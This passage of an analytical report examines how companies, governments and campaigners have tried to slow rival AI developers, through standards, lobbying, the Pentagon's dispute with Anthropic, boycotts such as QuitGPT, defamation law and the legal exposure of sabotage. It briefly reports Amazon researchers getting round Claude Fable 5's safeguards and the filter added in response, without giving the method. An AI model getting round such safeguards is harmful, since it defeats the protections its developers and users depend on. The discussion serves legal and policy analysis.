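A jury found that Allied Tube, the largest of the steel companies, had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury still held the company liable and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which was then tripled. The Supreme Court refused Allied Tube immunity because no government had given the association official authority and some voters on its standards stood to gain by excluding a competitor. Antitrust law allows private standards only if the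 people who set them guard against this kind of bias. The damages covered only the harm the code itself did in the market, not the effect of states adopting it. The steel companies would have been immune if they had made the same safety argument to state legislators instead.

AI companies are now writing standards of this kind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a plan to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. This could be very useful. But if the companies chose the scoring to make an absent competitor look dangerous, and that competitor lost customers as a result, *Allied Tube* suggests that the companies would have no antitrust immunity, even if they sincerely feared the competitor.

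### When it is fair to ask for a rule that hurts a rival

The railroads' campaign was lawful but unfair. They had a real argument, since heavy trucks do damage roads, but they deceived people about who was making it. A developer that wants the government to act against a rival should at least say openly that it is asking and what it stands to gain.

What the developer asks for also matters. Suppose a developer, Birch, fears its rival Cedar because Cedar's models may help people make biological weapons.

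Birch could propose a general rule that all could accept, requiring every developer of powerful models to test for this danger and fix what it finds. The rule wouldn't be unfair just because Cedar would suffer most, since Cedar would suffer because it has skipped the tests. A ban on lead in paprika likewise falls hardest on the companies that use lead. Birch can check its fairness by asking whether it would support the rule without knowing which of the two companies it would own.

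A company can disguise an attack on a rival as a general rule. For example, if Birch trains its models with 8 units of computing power and Cedar with 12, Birch might propose a limit of 10. The limit is reasonable if models become dangerous at about 10 units, but if they become dangerous at 5, Birch probably chose 10 to spare itself. The disguise is also unfair in itself, because Cedar can't answer an accusation that nobody has made. The rule may also hurt a harmless third company that uses 11 units.

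An order that names Cedar is more honest than a rule that targets it without saying so, and it spares companies that have done nothing wrong. But Cedar may have few allies against such an order, whereas many companies would have reason to resist a bad rule that burdened the whole industry. The government therefore owes Cedar more safeguards: evidence about Cedar's own conduct, a chance to reply, published reasons, and an end to the order once Cedar has fixed the problem. It should also treat any other developer with the same fault the same way.

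### The charge that Anthropic wants to disable its competitors

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules of the second kind. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that the company was using fear to pursue *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves rather than the public. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks compared the regulator Amodei wants to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and warned that it would hold up American models while China faced no such delay.

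The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that Anthropic's proposals could hurt its competitors. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. According to the article, only rich companies could afford the tests and the staff to deal with complicated rules. It adds that limits on open models would push their users towards paid services such as Anthropic's.

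Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow frontier companies, including itself, and help smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also said he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks.

The critics are right that fixed costs favour large companies. A rule that cost $20 million a year to comply with would take 0.03% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was reportedly earning in August, but 20% of the revenue of a company that earned $100 million. Even Kahn, who defends regulation, agrees that restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than family restaurants. But he points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

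An exemption for small companies removes most of this problem for start-ups, but it does not help a company that has just grown past the threshold and must pay costs that Anthropic did not face at the same stage. It also does not help the maker of an open model at the frontier. A test of safeguards may be hard for such a model to pass, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them. That may be a good reason to restrict it, but Anthropic would still gain customers.

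Other evidence favours Amodei. Rules for frontier developers would bind Anthropic as much as OpenAI and Google, which can also afford them, so Anthropic would gain little over its closest competitors. Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, a commentary from June 2026, calls the duties Anthropic had just proposed for developers "not ambitious". Duties that light are unlikely to crush anyone, though they would not burden Anthropic much either. After the government blocked two of Anthropic's models that month, the company still asked for strong regulation, as long as it applied equally to all frontier developers.

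The charge is therefore most plausible for open models and least plausible for small start-ups. A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so the charge doesn't show that the proposed rules are bad. As the Court said in *Noerr*, people with something to gain often supply the information that governments act on. But legislators should ask someone with no stake in the outcome where to set the thresholds.

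### Meta and Musk against OpenAI

In December 2024 Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. It argued that OpenAI had built its assets as a charity and should not turn them into private gains. Meta also said that if the plan succeeded, other start-ups might begin as charities for the tax advantages and convert once they were ready to make money. These arguments concern charities rather than dangerous AI, and Meta was competing with OpenAI, so the letter is not a good example of a safety-motivated act.

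The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Bonta approved the change with safety conditions, that OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025, and that the original nonprofit kept about 26% of the company. Bonta also declined to join Musk's lawsuit to undo the change.

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year. He claimed Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman and reverse the conversion.

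OpenAI said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had pushed for a for-profit arm in 2017, on condition that he controlled it, and that his lawsuit was a tactic to slow a rival. Musk denied this and asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. Giving up the money makes his stated motives easier to believe, but xAI would still have benefited if OpenAI had lost its chief executive and had to reorganise.

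On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so it did not decide who was right. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

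Goldman also quotes Kahn, who had long assumed that Musk's aim was the lawsuit itself rather than winning it. Even if Kahn was right, OpenAI would probably have failed to show that the suit was a sham. In January, the judge had let the case go to trial, citing a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman doubted that OpenAI could honestly claim to be committed to its nonprofit form. A suit with such evidence is unlikely to be objectively baseless, so Musk's motive would not have mattered.

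### The Pentagon's label

The government, rather than a competitor, started the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The dispute shows how officials can use their power over one company for reasons of their own. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use, but not those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and force it to supply its models without restrictions.

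The two threats are hard to reconcile, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out when it ruled for Anthropic in August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum it wrote after two of the three disputed actions. The government had largely abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic might tamper with models already in military systems, and conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than other AI models. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's public criticism. The court said that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not forbid every defence contractor to do any business with Anthropic.

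A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second label, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three judges thought the department had enough reason to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk. This label restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, so it is much narrower than the ban on all business with the company.

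### Amazon's warning and the June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

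The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. When the company did not, the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut the models off for everyone. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

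On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after almost three weeks. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that significantly advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

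The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws, so Amazon's method had not unlocked any special capability. Both could be right, because the weakness may have been minor while officials could still reasonably worry that someone would find a more serious one in such a capable model. That worry does not explain as clearly why an answer was needed in 90 minutes.

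Amazon probably did not mean to hurt Anthropic, because it had invested at least $13 billion in the company and stood to lose from a long shutdown. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected the order. Axios did not name the other companies that called. If any were Anthropic's competitors, they had an interest in the result, but petitioning immunity would protect them.

The government seems to have had several motives. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls even before Fable came out. Officials had also learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. A company that press reports identified as the likely recipient denied any such links. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access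 among the reported concerns. The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic for months, which may have made it less patient.

Its treatment of OpenAI suggests that this was more than a grudge. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that they had also first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

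The government gave outsiders little chance to judge its reasons. It did not publish the order when it issued it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the export laws for AI services that anyone can use online.

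### Letting a public body decide

A public body can refuse requests that are self-serving or honestly mistaken. Meta and Musk each failed to stop OpenAI's conversion. The official who received Meta's request had no competing AI business and could impose safety conditions instead of only granting or refusing the request.

This protection depends on how the public body works. Bonta had ten months between Meta's letter and the end of OpenAI's conversion, while the White House acted on Amazon's warning in about a day. Axios reports that officials spent hours talking to Anthropic first, but a source at the company said that officials gave no details of the threat on the call setting the 90-minute deadline.

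A public body can also come to rely on the companies it is supposed to judge, because they know the technology best. The engineers' society unknowingly made this mistake when it let a man answer a letter he had helped write. An AI regulator could do the same if it asked one developer's experts to assess another's model.

Officials with aims of their own are harder to guard against, because the person who complains to them cannot control what they do next. Jassy warned Bessent about the whole industry, but the government issued an order against one company. Anyone who reports a developer that the government already dislikes should expect officials to go further than the evidence justifies.

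A safety-motivated actor can reduce these risks by telling the developer first, as Amazon did, and by disclosing any interest it has in the outcome. It can put its evidence in writing for others to check, and ask for a remedy that would apply to any company with the same fault. Where it has a choice, it should take its case to a body that must hear both sides and explain its decision.

Careful procedures take time, however. The district court took six months to rule on the Pentagon's actions, and the leading developers may be only weeks apart, so a developer could lose its lead because of a mistaken order long before a judge reversed it. In a real emergency, the government could issue a short-term order that expires unless officials renew it after a hearing.

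## Public campaigns and boycotts against one company

Someone who can't persuade a public body to act against a developer can appeal to the developer's customers instead. Each customer decides separately, which gives some protection against a campaigner's honest mistake. But customers seldom hear the company's side, and many have only seen a post on social media.

### Why choose one target

If a million people each cancel a $20 monthly subscription to the same company, it loses $20 million a month, and its managers know why. Each company would lose only $2 million a month if the cancellations were spread evenly over ten. With a single target, supporters can also see whether they have won, and other companies learn that the same conduct might lose them customers.

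In *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, an Irish Examiner reprint of a Guardian article from March 2026, the historian Rutger Bregman argues that the best boycotts are narrow and easy. Starting in 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's buses for 381 days rather than trying to end all segregation at once. Bregman thinks campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed because leaving those companies is too hard, but that anyone can cancel ChatGPT in ten seconds and find an equally good chatbot.

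The marketing professor Scott Galloway started with a boycott of ten companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). According to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, the advertising scholar Lucy Atkinson doubted that it would work, because people use these companies for so many everyday things. Galloway later concentrated on ChatGPT.

The Nestlé boycott, another of Bregman's examples, also affected other formula makers. American activists began it in 1977 because Nestlé was promoting baby formula in poor countries, where mothers often had to mix it with dirty water. In 1981 the World Health Organization adopted a marketing code for all formula makers. The activists suspended the boycott in 1984 after Nestlé agreed to follow the code.

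But a boycott may work best against a company that isn't the most dangerous one. QuitGPT, the campaign Bregman was supporting, conceded on its website in February 2026 that Musk's AI company was "way worse" than OpenAI. It chose OpenAI because hardly anyone used Musk's chatbot, while OpenAI was famous, unprofitable and losing market share. Someone who wants to lower the risk from AI has to choose a target by how careful each developer is, regardless of how many customers it has.

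### The forum debate over OpenAI

*OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed boycotting OpenAI on safety grounds. OpenAI had not given its safety researchers the computing power it had promised, several safety leaders had left, and the company had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. The post suggested that subscribers boycott the company until it accepted the demands of Right to Warn, an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to report dangers. Supporters could each choose which demands OpenAI had to meet before ending their boycott, so people with different concerns could join.

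One objection was that the boycott singled out OpenAI unfairly. The post replied that OpenAI was probably the worst offender and that other companies would follow the perceived leader. The first reply is good if true. The second would justify boycotting a company no worse than its competitors, which is fair only if the boycotters are ready to boycott any competitor that doesn't follow.

Another objection was that the demands were too small. If OpenAI met them, supporters would have to either resubscribe to a company they still considered dangerous or break their word. Any boycott meant to slow a developer faces a similar problem. A company may give in to a demand that does little harm to its business, but it has little reason to negotiate if the boycott will end only when it stops its main work.

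The most serious objection is that customers move to another frontier developer. The 2024 post recommended Claude as an easy replacement for ChatGPT, and QuitGPT's organisers mentioned Claude and Gemini, though they preferred open-source models. Easier switching will lead more people to join a boycott, but a larger share of their money will go to other frontier developers. Bregman's comparison with Montgomery fails here because the bus boycotters walked, drove or shared cars instead of paying another segregated bus company.

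Events in late 2026 offer little support for some campaigners' hope that a crisis at OpenAI would frighten investors away from the whole industry. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion only weeks after Anthropic had raised $81 billion. When news of OpenAI's slower growth came out on 4 December, shares in some of the industry's suppliers fell sharply, partly for other reasons, but Anthropic's shares hardly moved.

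A boycott of every developer would avoid the problem of users switching from one developer to another. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, called for one in September, arguing that the leading companies were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. This is much closer to a safety-motivated boycott than QuitGPT was. But people would have to give up a kind of product rather than a brand, and Bregman thinks boycotts that require this sort of sacrifice fail.

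Singling out one developer might still lower the risk if customers moved from a careless company to a careful one. But the careful company would then be under pressure to keep its new customers satisfied, which might make it less willing to pause.

### How QuitGPT began and what it wanted

QuitGPT began in January 2026, after reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. The organisers also objected that US immigration officials screened job applicants with a tool built on GPT-4. They told the whistleblower charity Psst.org, in *Raving Against the Machine*, that 20 million people had viewed their first Instagram post.

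The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. The organisers wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to political funds backed by big technology companies. They also wanted OpenAI to bar anyone from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

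Safety played a small part in the campaign. In February the organisers gave six main reasons on their website: political spending, psychosis among users, emotional dependence on chatbots, advertising, environmental damage, and OpenAI's departure from its original mission. They criticised OpenAI's spending against AI regulation and mentioned employees who had left over the leaders' "recklessness", but they did not list the danger of losing control of advanced AI as a reason. They told Psst.org that they were "not an anti-AI movement".

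QuitGPT is at most a borderline case of targeted slowing. Its organisers wrote of pushing OpenAI "over the edge", which would certainly have slowed the company. But they wanted to punish and deter its political conduct, and OpenAI could have met all their demands without delaying a model.

### Counting the people who quit

In February QuitGPT counted people who had shared its message on social media or joined on its website. By early March it claimed 2.5 million, a figure that combined cancellations, pledges and social media posts, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. By June the total was four million. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* quotes the organisers as saying that this total came from signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data".

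Such a total can include people who never paid for ChatGPT, or who shared a post but kept using the product, and it may count the same person more than once. MediaPost reported in March that the campaign's website claimed 1.5 million cancelled subscriptions, but the organisers later told Psst.org that they had directly caused just over 200,000. They also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, although OpenAI had no publicly traded shares from which to measure this.

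Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times the previous day's total, according to estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. Lee didn't say how many people this was, so it could be a few thousand or far more. QuitGPT's organisers have since spoken of a rise of almost 600%.

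The number of people using the app is a better guide. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% on that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but the total was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Visits to its website fell more, by 17% over the week. On Monday the app's worldwide daily users rose by 3%.

American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. Claude was also in the news because of Anthropic's own dispute with the Pentagon, so its gains can't all be due to the boycott.

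### What became of OpenAI

OpenAI was considerably larger at the end of 2026 than when the boycott began.

| | Around the start of the boycott | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | More than 900 million | About 1.2 billion |
| Paying individuals and business users | More than 59 million | More than 100 million |
| Annualised revenue | More than $20 billion | About $50 billion |

OpenAI's February figure of 50 million paying users covered only individuals, while its December figure includes businesses (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). To make the two comparable, the table adds to the February figure the nine million paying business users that OpenAI reported that month, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

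OpenAI kept growing, but it might have grown faster without the boycott. In July, PCWPlus' *A ChatGPT új felhasználói rekordja valójában az AI őrület lassulásának előjele* reported that ChatGPT would reach a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned. But other factors were also hurting ChatGPT, whose share of the American mobile market had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year before the boycott, according to Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*.

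OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% between the second and third quarters. It stopped growing only in the autumn, when it stayed flat for two months and ended November about 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Reports attributed this to a badly received model and strong competition, not to the boycott, which had peaked nine months earlier. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Much of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, which choose their suppliers for many reasons.

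The boycott may have affected OpenAI's conduct more than its revenue. Within days, Altman admitted that the company should not have rushed the Pentagon deal and promised to amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans (eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes his post). OpenAI's employees and many commentators had also objected, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to customers.

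These figures are very weak evidence about the pace of AI development. If 200,000 people permanently cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $48 million a year. Forlini reported that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of its cash in 2026 and had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so the loss would be about a thousandth of the cash used that year. Even in Alberto's deliberately extreme scenario, where ten million users leave and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI loses only about $120 million a year.

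Alberto thought that most of those who left had used ChatGPT for free. Free users bring in some advertising money and useful data, but answering their questions takes computing power that OpenAI could use for research. A mass departure of free users might therefore slow OpenAI less than it slowed whichever company they joined, and Anthropic was short of computing power that spring.

Anyone claiming that a boycott slowed a developer would need evidence that the lost income led the company to postpone a training run, hire fewer researchers or buy fewer computers. They would also need evidence that the departing customers had not helped another leading developer speed up before concluding that the frontier had slowed.

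### When the law protects a boycott

In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to press for desegregation and for jobs in the town's shops and police. Organisers posted watchers outside the shops, wrote down who went in, and read the names aloud at meetings. Some people attacked those who broke the boycott. The merchants sued, partly for interference with their business, and a Mississippi court awarded them about $1.25 million.

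The US Supreme Court overturned the award in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). It held that the Constitution protects a peaceful boycott meant to bring about political change, even one designed to make businesses lose money. The Constitution also protected naming people who broke the boycott, although it embarrassed them. The merchants could recover only losses caused by violence, and only from people who took part in it, authorised it, or belonged to a group with unlawful aims and intended to further those aims.

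In April 2026 a young man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been active on an online server run by the campaign group Pause AI. Pause AI and a separate group, Stop AI, condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Under *Claiborne*, a group would be liable for an attack if it helped plan it, but not merely for sharing the attacker's opinions.

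The protection doesn't extend to competitors who boycott for their own profit. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), Washington lawyers had refused to defend more poor clients until their fees rose. Within about two weeks, the city raised their hourly rates from $30 in court and $20 outside it to $35 for both. The lawyers argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence. The Supreme Court accepted that the cause might be worthwhile, but held the boycott illegal per se because the lawyers had joined together to raise their own prices. The boycotters in Port Gibson had wanted equal rights rather than a commercial advantage.

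Customers who leave OpenAI because of its politics or safety record are much more like the residents of Port Gibson than like the lawyers. If three rival developers agreed to stop buying OpenAI's services and hoped to gain its customers, they would be more like the lawyers. A sincere demand about safety would not by itself let them rely on *Claiborne*.

### Defamation

A campaign may be free to call for a boycott but still be liable for *defamation*, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Calling a developer reckless is usually an opinion, which American law protects, but saying that it hid a failed safety test is a factual claim, and the developer can sue if the claim is false.

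The US Supreme Court made defamation suits much harder for public officials to win in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An advertisement supporting the civil rights movement had contained several mistakes about the police in Montgomery, and an Alabama jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000. The Court held that an official must prove *actual malice*, which means that the speaker published the statement knowing it was false or seriously doubting it was true, whatever their feelings toward the official.

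The Court later applied the same rule to public figures. American courts often treat a famous company involved in a public controversy as a public figure, and a leading AI developer would probably qualify. A small data-centre company might not qualify, and could then win some damages by proving only that the campaigner had been careless.

A case about loudspeakers shows how much honest error the rule allows. In 1970 a reviewer for *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments from a Bose speaker seemed to wander "about the room", when he had actually heard it move along the wall between the speakers. Bose sued, but in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because the badly chosen phrase did not prove that the reviewer knew it was false. An evaluator who described an AI test imprecisely could make the same defence, but would face more legal risk for leaving out a second test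 that contradicted the first.

Campaigners have less protection in England, where a speaker normally has to prove that a statement was true or rely on another defence, such as public interest. But a company suing there must show serious financial loss.

### The judgment against Greenpeace

Greenpeace owes $345 million for its part in the campaign against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, unless it wins its appeal. Thousands of people protested near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota in 2016 and 2017. The pipeline's developer, Energy Transfer, accused Greenpeace of spreading lies about the project and helping protesters trespass and damage property. Greenpeace said that Native Americans led the protests and that it played only a small part.

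In March 2025 a local jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay about $667 million. The judge, James Gion, later cut this by almost half. On 2 November 2026 he refused Greenpeace a new trial (KFGO, *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial*, 2026). He rejected its argument that jurors had been biased (Bismarck Source, *Judge Refuses Second Trial in $345 Million Dakota Access Pipeline Lawsuit*, 2026), and Greenpeace said it would appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

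Greenpeace (2026) calls the case a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, a suit meant to silence critics through its cost. A committee of lawyers and scholars who watched the whole trial also thought it unfair, complaining of a biased judge, a tainted jury and damages unsupported by evidence (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace’s rights to a fair trial, lawyers say*). The committee was hardly neutral, since one member had spent years fighting Chevron in court. Greenpeace has sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands in return, and that case was moving forward in June 2026 (Drugmand, 2026, *Greenpeace’s Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances*).

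The $345 million is a poor estimate of what an ordinary boycott risks, because much of the case concerned trespass and damage, which a campaign that only asks people to cancel subscriptions would not involve. The risk also depends on where the company sues. California lets defendants ask a judge to dismiss a weak suit over public speech early and make the company pay their legal costs, but North Dakota had no such law. A company might still sue a San Francisco campaigner in another state.

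Even a campaigner who eventually wins may spend years in court. Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace in 2017. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2019, but the company sued again in state court within days. A small AI campaign group would probably run out of money long before an appeal. Such a group can lower the risk by keeping the evidence for each factual claim, asking the company to respond before publishing, and correcting mistakes quickly.

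### Edison's warning about alternating current

In the late 1880s Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current, while George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which was cheaper to send over long distances. Edison's side warned the public that alternating current was deadly. This was partly true. Badly insulated high-voltage wires hung over New York's streets, and in October 1889 they killed a lineman, John Feeks, in front of a lunchtime crowd.

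The most energetic campaigner was Harold Brown, an engineer who claimed to be independent. In July 1888 he gave a dog direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts before an audience at Columbia College in New York. The dog survived, and Brown then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Spectators objected that the earlier shocks had weakened it. Brown also helped arrange for New York to use Westinghouse generators in its first electric chair, and urged legislators to cap the voltage of alternating current at a level that would have removed its main advantage.

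In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed letters stolen from Brown's office. They showed that Edison's company had been helping him and paying some of his costs. The campaign did not stop alternating current. Edison's company merged with a competitor in 1892 to form General Electric, which sold alternating-current systems itself. Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair in 1893.

Edison may well have believed his warnings. But Brown's audience had no reason to suspect that Brown, who chose the voltages, had help from a company that would profit from the result.

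### Facebook's hidden campaign against Google

In May 2011 two employees of the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller urged American journalists to investigate a Google feature called Social Circle, which they said invaded people's privacy. One of them offered to help the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian write an article about the feature and place it in a major newspaper. Soghoian asked who was paying, and when the firm would not tell him, he published the emails.

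Reporters soon discovered that the client was Facebook. The company denied wanting a smear campaign but admitted it should have raised the issue openly. Burson-Marsteller said it should have refused the work on those terms. Soghoian, a frequent critic of Google, thought the PR firm had exaggerated the problem. Whatever was true in the complaint got little attention once the coverage shifted to Facebook.

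### Whether the payer taints a true warning

A warning can be true even if a competitor paid for it. If an AI developer discovers that a rival's model helps people make biological weapons, the public is better off hearing about it. Competitors are often best able to find such faults, so requiring them to keep quiet would protect dangerous products.

But most people can't repeat the test, so they have to judge how likely the tester was to report a danger that wasn't there. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and an independent tester would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 69%. If the alarm comes from a competitor's tester, who is equally good at finding real dangers but raises the alarm 60% of the time when a model is safe, the chance is only 27%. If the competitor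 hides its role, people will think the chance is 69% when they should think it is 27%.

Concealing who paid for a warning is therefore deceptive even when every sentence in it is accurate. Disclosure lets people discount the warning and lets the accused company point out what the payer left out, but it does not fix a biased test. Brown's demonstration would have been just as misleading if Edison's backing had been public. A competitor can do more for its credibility by publishing the whole method, because it hardly matters who paid for a test that anyone can repeat. It can also run the same test on its own model and release both results, or pay an outside evaluator who may publish whatever it finds.

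Disclosure can also make people too suspicious, and they may dismiss a real danger because a competitor reported it. This gives an honest company some reason to hide its name, but hiding it can backfire if the name comes out anyway, as it did in the Facebook affair.

American law also treats a competitor more strictly than a charity. The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets a company sue a competitor over false or misleading claims about the company's products in commercial advertising. The company generally doesn't have to prove that the competitor knew the claims were false. So if a developer wrongly claimed in advertisements that a rival's model was unsafe, its sincere belief might not protect it, although the same belief could protect an independent campaigner from a defamation suit.

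## Covert sabotage and its record

*Sabotage* means damaging a rival's work secretly or by force, for example by corrupting its code or wrecking its machines. Unlike a misleading advertisement, secret damage may go unnoticed, which leaves the developer unable to respond. Nearly every form of sabotage is a crime when a private person or company commits it, whatever the motive.

### The laws a saboteur breaks

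| Kind of law | What it forbids | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | Entering a computer without permission, or damaging what is on it | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Property crime | Destroying machines, cables or buildings | State laws on vandalism and arson |
| Trade secrets | Taking confidential code, plans or model weights | Economic Espionage Act |
| Fraud and bribery | Lying to get access, or paying a rival's staff to betray it | Wire fraud law; state bribery laws |
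| Civil wrongs | Harming a business by unlawful means | Interference with contract |

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, someone who deliberately damages a computer and causes at least $5,000 of loss can go to prison for up to ten years, even for a first offence. If the damage kills somebody, the sentence can be life in prison.

Insiders can also be prosecuted for damaging their employer's systems. Michael Thomas, who managed the computers at a Texas software company, deleted files and backups before he quit. He argued that deleting files was part of his job. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because his permission to use the system did not allow him to damage it.

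A saboteur might plead necessity, which can excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Courts usually require the harm to be imminent and the defendant to have had no lawful alternative. In 2003 protesters broke into a British airbase and damaged vehicles to hinder American bombers bound for Iraq. Some argued they were preventing the crime of aggression. The House of Lords rejected this defence in *R v Jones* (2006), because aggression is a crime in international law but not in English law. Someone who attacked an AI developer would have an even weaker claim to be preventing a crime, since few countries forbid training a powerful model.

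### Companies against companies

The best-known British case involved deception rather than physical damage. In the early 1990s, a British Airways team used passenger information that Virgin Atlantic kept on a booking system rented from British Airways. Staff approached those passengers and tried to switch them to British Airways flights, sometimes while posing as Virgin employees. When Virgin's founder, Richard Branson, complained, British Airways suggested he was only seeking publicity, and he sued for libel.

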